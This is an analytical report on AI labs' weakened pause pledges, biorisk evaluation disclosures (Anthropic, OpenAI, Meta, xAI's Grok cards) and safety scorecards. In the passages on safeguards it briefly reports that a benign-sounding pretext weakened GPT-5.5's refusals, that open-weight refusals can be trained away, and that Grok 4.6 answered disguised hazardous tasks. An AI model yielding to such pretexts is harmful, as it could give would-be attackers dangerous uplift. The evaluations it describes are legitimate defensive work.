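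### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic went much further in version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, when it dropped its core promise to pause development unilaterally if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

Gallagher recounts the reasons two Anthropic leaders gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under the old rule, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

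Karnofsky's argument deserves weight in biology, where test results are often ambiguous. If one reading of a result would stop the company's main business, staff have a strong reason to prefer another. Removing the requirement to stop could make the assessments more candid, but it also means that Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop when an assessment finds danger.

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this outcome. They wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing providers that fund frontier models will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Gallagher accepts much of Anthropic's account of the pressure, but she thinks the promise failed because it bound only Anthropic, and that an independent body should therefore write standards that bind every lab.

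SB 53 did not prevent the change. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, since its rule on halting development appears only in its Preparedness Framework.

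### Meta's framework and open weights

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Under the framework, Meta rates a model high risk if it would significantly help someone carry out one of the listed catastrophic scenarios. Meta restricts such a model to a small research team and does not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would uniquely enable one of the scenarios, Meta rates it critical risk and stops development.

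Two months later, Meta released the first Llama 4 models with open weights. It wrote in the model card that it had used expert-designed evaluations to test whether Llama 4 could help malicious actors plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. It gave no scores from those evaluations and no risk rating under its framework. By releasing the models, Meta implied that it judged the risk moderate or lower, but outsiders had no results to check this against.

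This matters more for Llama than for a model that stays on a company's servers. The classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on do not work once someone has downloaded a model, and a skilled user can train away its refusals. Meta therefore had to judge correctly what the model could do without safeguards.

Companies that release open models also see safety advantages in them. Mistral, a French developer, told Axios that open weights let businesses build in the controls they need and let independent experts scrutinise the models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

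In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, and kept its weights private, so it can filter the model's answers, close accounts or withdraw access. Meta also strengthened its written rules. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credited Meta's framework with more detail on how the company identifies risks and models threats. The institute still urged Meta to make its thresholds measurable and to set up audits of whether it follows the framework.

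### Four labs weaken their pause pledges

The same review, published in July 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

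Axios cautioned that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But the finding about OpenAI and Anthropic rests on public documents, OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, rather than on the reviewers' opinions. The changes don't show that either lab released a biologically dangerous model, but they make it easier for a lab that develops one to proceed within its own rules.

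Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a collective pause within days of each other in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support one. The institute noted that every such offer depends on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on the same verifiable terms. No company has offered to stop first, although the promise all four labs made in Seoul to hold back dangerous models did not depend on what their rivals did.

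## Evidence from outside reviews and scorecards

A lab can publish its safety report on time, follow its own rules, and still draw a conclusion that its test results don't support. Some outside reviewers have read the reports closely to check for unsupported conclusions. Others have graded the companies on scorecards, which mostly measure other things.

### Strong scores, unexplained conclusions

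When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it judged the model to be close to, but below, its High threshold in biology. It reported four biology tests, and o3 matched or beat human experts on most of them. OpenAI did not explain why these results did not indicate meaningful help to a novice, or what results would have.

By June 2025 critics were making the same complaint about Google and Anthropic. They added that the labs' elicitation was often weak, so even high scores might understate what a model could do. In cybersecurity, for example, Google's Project Zero team raised the top score on one set of Meta's tests from 5 percent to 100 percent by giving the models better tools.

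The choice of test format can also hide a model's progress. One of OpenAI's four tests was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. OpenAI asked for the single correct answer to each question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent. After OpenAI published its report, SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, recommended a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. As Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, o1 scored 35 percent in that format and o3 44 percent. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation in time, but readers of its report saw no sign of this substantial improvement.

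### What the labs left out

Reed and colleagues examined three of the most detailed safety reports of spring 2025, those for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked each chemical or biological benchmark against STREAM, a list of what a reader needs to know to judge such a test, such as the number of questions, the human scores used for comparison, and the elicitation methods. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored each item independently, and all three then settled disagreements together. They sent their findings to the labs for comment.

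The counts below are for the test that each lab documented best.

| Safety report | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | 26% |

No lab gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said which results would have overturned its conclusion. Google also left out human scores, reporting only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat the experts on three of its six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

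These counts measure disclosure, so a low count does not show that a test was bad. The researchers helped write the checklist, which appeared after all three reports. It does not cover uplift trials or open-ended probing by experts, and Anthropic in particular relied on more than benchmarks.

### What the tests measure

In June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI published Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review of eight labs' biological testing. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had already scored close to the maximum on most of the public benchmarks.

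Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than the other common benchmarks because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to find online. ProtocolQA, by contrast, tests whether a model can find an error inserted into a published laboratory protocol, and a real attacker could look up the correct version.

A low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because answering questions is very different from making a weapon. Ho and Berg therefore thought the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but they largely agreed with Anthropic's precautionary decision to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It is harder to justify declaring a model safe when it has scored high.

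### A worked example: Grok 4.5 and the missing threshold

xAI did this in July 2026. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the company reported that the model scored 65.5 percent on the VCT with its safeguards switched off. It called the model's knowledge "solid but sub-threshold" and concluded that it would give "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". It did not state the threshold.

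Three months earlier, in its card for Grok 4.20, xAI had listed a human baseline of 22 percent, from expert virologists who answered questions in their own specialities with internet access. Grok 4.5 scored almost three times as high, but the comparison may be unfair because the experts took the harder format and xAI did not say which format it used for Grok 4.5.

Grok 4.5 very probably outperforms the average expert on these questions, whichever format xAI used. If it was the easier one, Grok 4.5 scored 6.5 percentage points above o3, which had scored twice as high as the experts on the harder format. The same score on the harder format would be a stronger result. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52 percent, higher than any other model SecureBio had tried and any human expert who had taken the test.

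xAI's own rules do not supply the missing number. Its first attempt, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), offered 15 percent on the VCT as an example of a threshold, but this was a placeholder in a draft for future models. By December 2025 the company had moved to a different kind of limit. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), it could release a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limit concerns how often a model refuses, and a highly capable model could meet it.

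The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026, eight days before Grok 4.5 came out. It has no numerical threshold for biology. xAI promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", and to review "risk tiers" that it does not list.

| Model | VCT score | xAI framework in force | Biological threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 54% | December 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
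| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 65.5% | June 2026 | No number |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 67.4% | June 2026 | No number |

xAI made a more specific claim the following month. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), it wrote that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds", and it cited the June document as the place that defines them. A reader who follows the reference finds no score to compare with 67.4 percent.

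xAI's conclusion about Grok 4.5 therefore does not follow from what it published. The VCT measures help with laboratory problems, which is the kind of help a trained person would want, and the model did very well on it. xAI may have an internal threshold and a good reason for setting it above 65.5 percent. But a threshold that outsiders cannot find is hard to reconcile with the transparency that xAI promised in Seoul.

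The company has a better argument for the release itself. In xAI's internal tests with all safeguards on, Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 2.1 percent of dangerous biology questions and 3.3 percent of dangerous chemistry questions. Both rates are within the old limit of 5 percent, assuming the questions were comparable. These results support the claim that the safeguards worked on those questions, but they don't show that the model lacked dangerous knowledge.

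xAI also changed its description of the testing conditions between editions of the card. In the first, dated 14 July, it wrote that it had run one set of multiple-choice tests on hazardous knowledge with safeguards on. In the revision six days later, it wrote that it had run the biology and chemistry tests without safeguards unless otherwise stated, and it reported the same scores.

### Quiz scores and real uplift

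The labs' defenders can reply that even a perfect quiz score would not enable someone to make a weapon. Ho and Berg report that sceptics emphasise the need for manual skill learned by doing experiments and for access to a well-equipped laboratory.

A trial published in 2026 gives this reply some support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 percent of those given AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those now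 on sale.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another study from 2026, found that on tasks done at a computer, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without them. The two results suggest that models had become good at supplying knowledge before they could make up for a lack of laboratory skill. Someone who already has that skill might benefit more, but neither trial tested such people.

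However, this reply does not justify the labs' reasoning. If quiz scores are weak evidence about uplift, a lab cannot use them to show that uplift is limited. It needs to run trials with people or rely on its safeguards.

### Safeguards as the main defence

OpenAI takes the second approach for GPT-5.6. It argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain, so an attacker who completes one step should still fail later. With this argument, a lab no longer has to prove that its model lacks dangerous knowledge, but outsiders need to know how well the safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

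*Biosecurity at the frontier*, which xAI published on 1 September 2026, reports an outside test of Grok 4.6. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, gave the model routine research tasks mixed with 46 tasks that hid a biological hazard, for example in a mislabelled data file. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones. It was the only model tested to score above 50 percent on both.

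Grok 4.6 ranked well, but it still failed to refuse about two in five of LatchBio's hazardous tasks. In xAI's own test, it had refused every dangerous biology question. The most likely reason for the difference is that LatchBio disguised its requests, as a careful attacker would. LatchBio's tasks did not ask for instructions for a complete weapon, so the failures do not show that Grok would help someone build one.

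LatchBio tested the model after its release and reported a "significant improvement" over the versions of Grok 4.6 it had tried earlier. xAI had evidently improved the model's behaviour after release. The published figures are therefore for the September version, and the safeguards on release day in August were probably weaker.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before release but had access for only a week. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters so that SecureBio could examine the model itself. Three experts spent about 22 hours questioning it. The model usually withheld practical detail, but giving a harmless-sounding reason for a request sometimes weakened its refusals, and some refusals still contained part of the answer. SecureBio concluded that this behaviour probably limited how much the model could help novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from using it.

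Safeguards also vary widely between models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates for dangerous questions ranged from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, though many of the models with the lowest rates were older or smaller.

Outside testing also has limits. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that companies often decide what the testers may examine, and that nothing requires companies to act on the findings.

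### Whether more detail would be dangerous

Labs have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A full set of questions about weaponising a pathogen could help an attacker, and publishing a test can spoil it, because future models may train on the answers.

Ho and Berg accept this but doubt that it explains all the gaps. Their example is Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon. People using only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set its level of concern at five times that score, or 125 percent. Either the scale went above 100 percent or no participant could have reached that level. Anthropic did not give the scale, though doing so seems unlikely to have helped a terrorist.

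Reed and colleagues suggest that labs publish one sample question with the dangerous details removed, and let an independent body confirm that the elicitation was sound. A threshold score, such as the one missing from xAI's cards, would be even safer to publish because it contains no biology.

### The scorecards

Several groups have tried to compare companies more broadly. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management in 2025 and later that year graded twelve safety frameworks in detail. The Midas Project, which brought the complaints against OpenAI under California law, runs the Seoul Tracker. The website AI Lab Watch scored labs on their safety practices. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) looks for public evidence that sixteen companies had kept their promises. The Future of Life Institute has an independent panel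 grade companies for its index.

| Scorecard | Date | What it measures | Results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI ratings | July 2025 | Maturity of risk management, largely from published policies | Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 18% | Good policies can score well even if a company ignores them |
| SaferAI framework study | December 2025 | Twelve frameworks on 65 criteria | Scores from 8% to 35% | Grades the text, not the conduct |
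| Seoul Tracker | 2025 | Whether signatories published frameworks that meet the Seoul commitments | Signatories with no framework did worst | Does not test whether companies follow their frameworks |
| AI Lab Watch | 2024–2025 | Safety practices visible to the public | Anthropic ranked first | Largely one researcher's judgement |
| Wang and colleagues | August 2025 | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | OpenAI first with 83%; average just over half | Counts undisclosed work as no work |
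| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | Safety practices and policies across many kinds of risk | Four labs had weakened or voided their pause pledges | Biological risk is only one part |

Most of these projects grade the quality of a company's promises or how much it discloses. SaferAI's framework study shows that the standard is low even for promises, since a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still score only 52 percent. Wang and colleagues come closest to checking whether companies kept their promises, but they too could judge only what companies had made public.

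That limitation matters most for the security of model files, where the average score was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. Some of those companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

The rankings differ because the scorecards measure different things. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, which also cover labelling AI-generated content and paying people who report flaws, among other things. Anthropic came first in SaferAI's ratings, which focus on how a company identifies and controls severe risks. It led OpenAI by only two percentage points, which is too small a gap to mean much when the scores depend on judgement.

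Two scorecards ranked Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders for a similar reason. In July 2025, SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead based on its written commitments. That same month, an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which covered a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D.

A company's rating can also fall without the company becoming less safe. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating in 2025 partly because the company had narrowed its promise to protect model files from insiders, though its actual defences may not have changed. A scorecard based on public documents would immediately reflect a weakened promise, but it might not reflect a company's undisclosed failure to keep a strong one.
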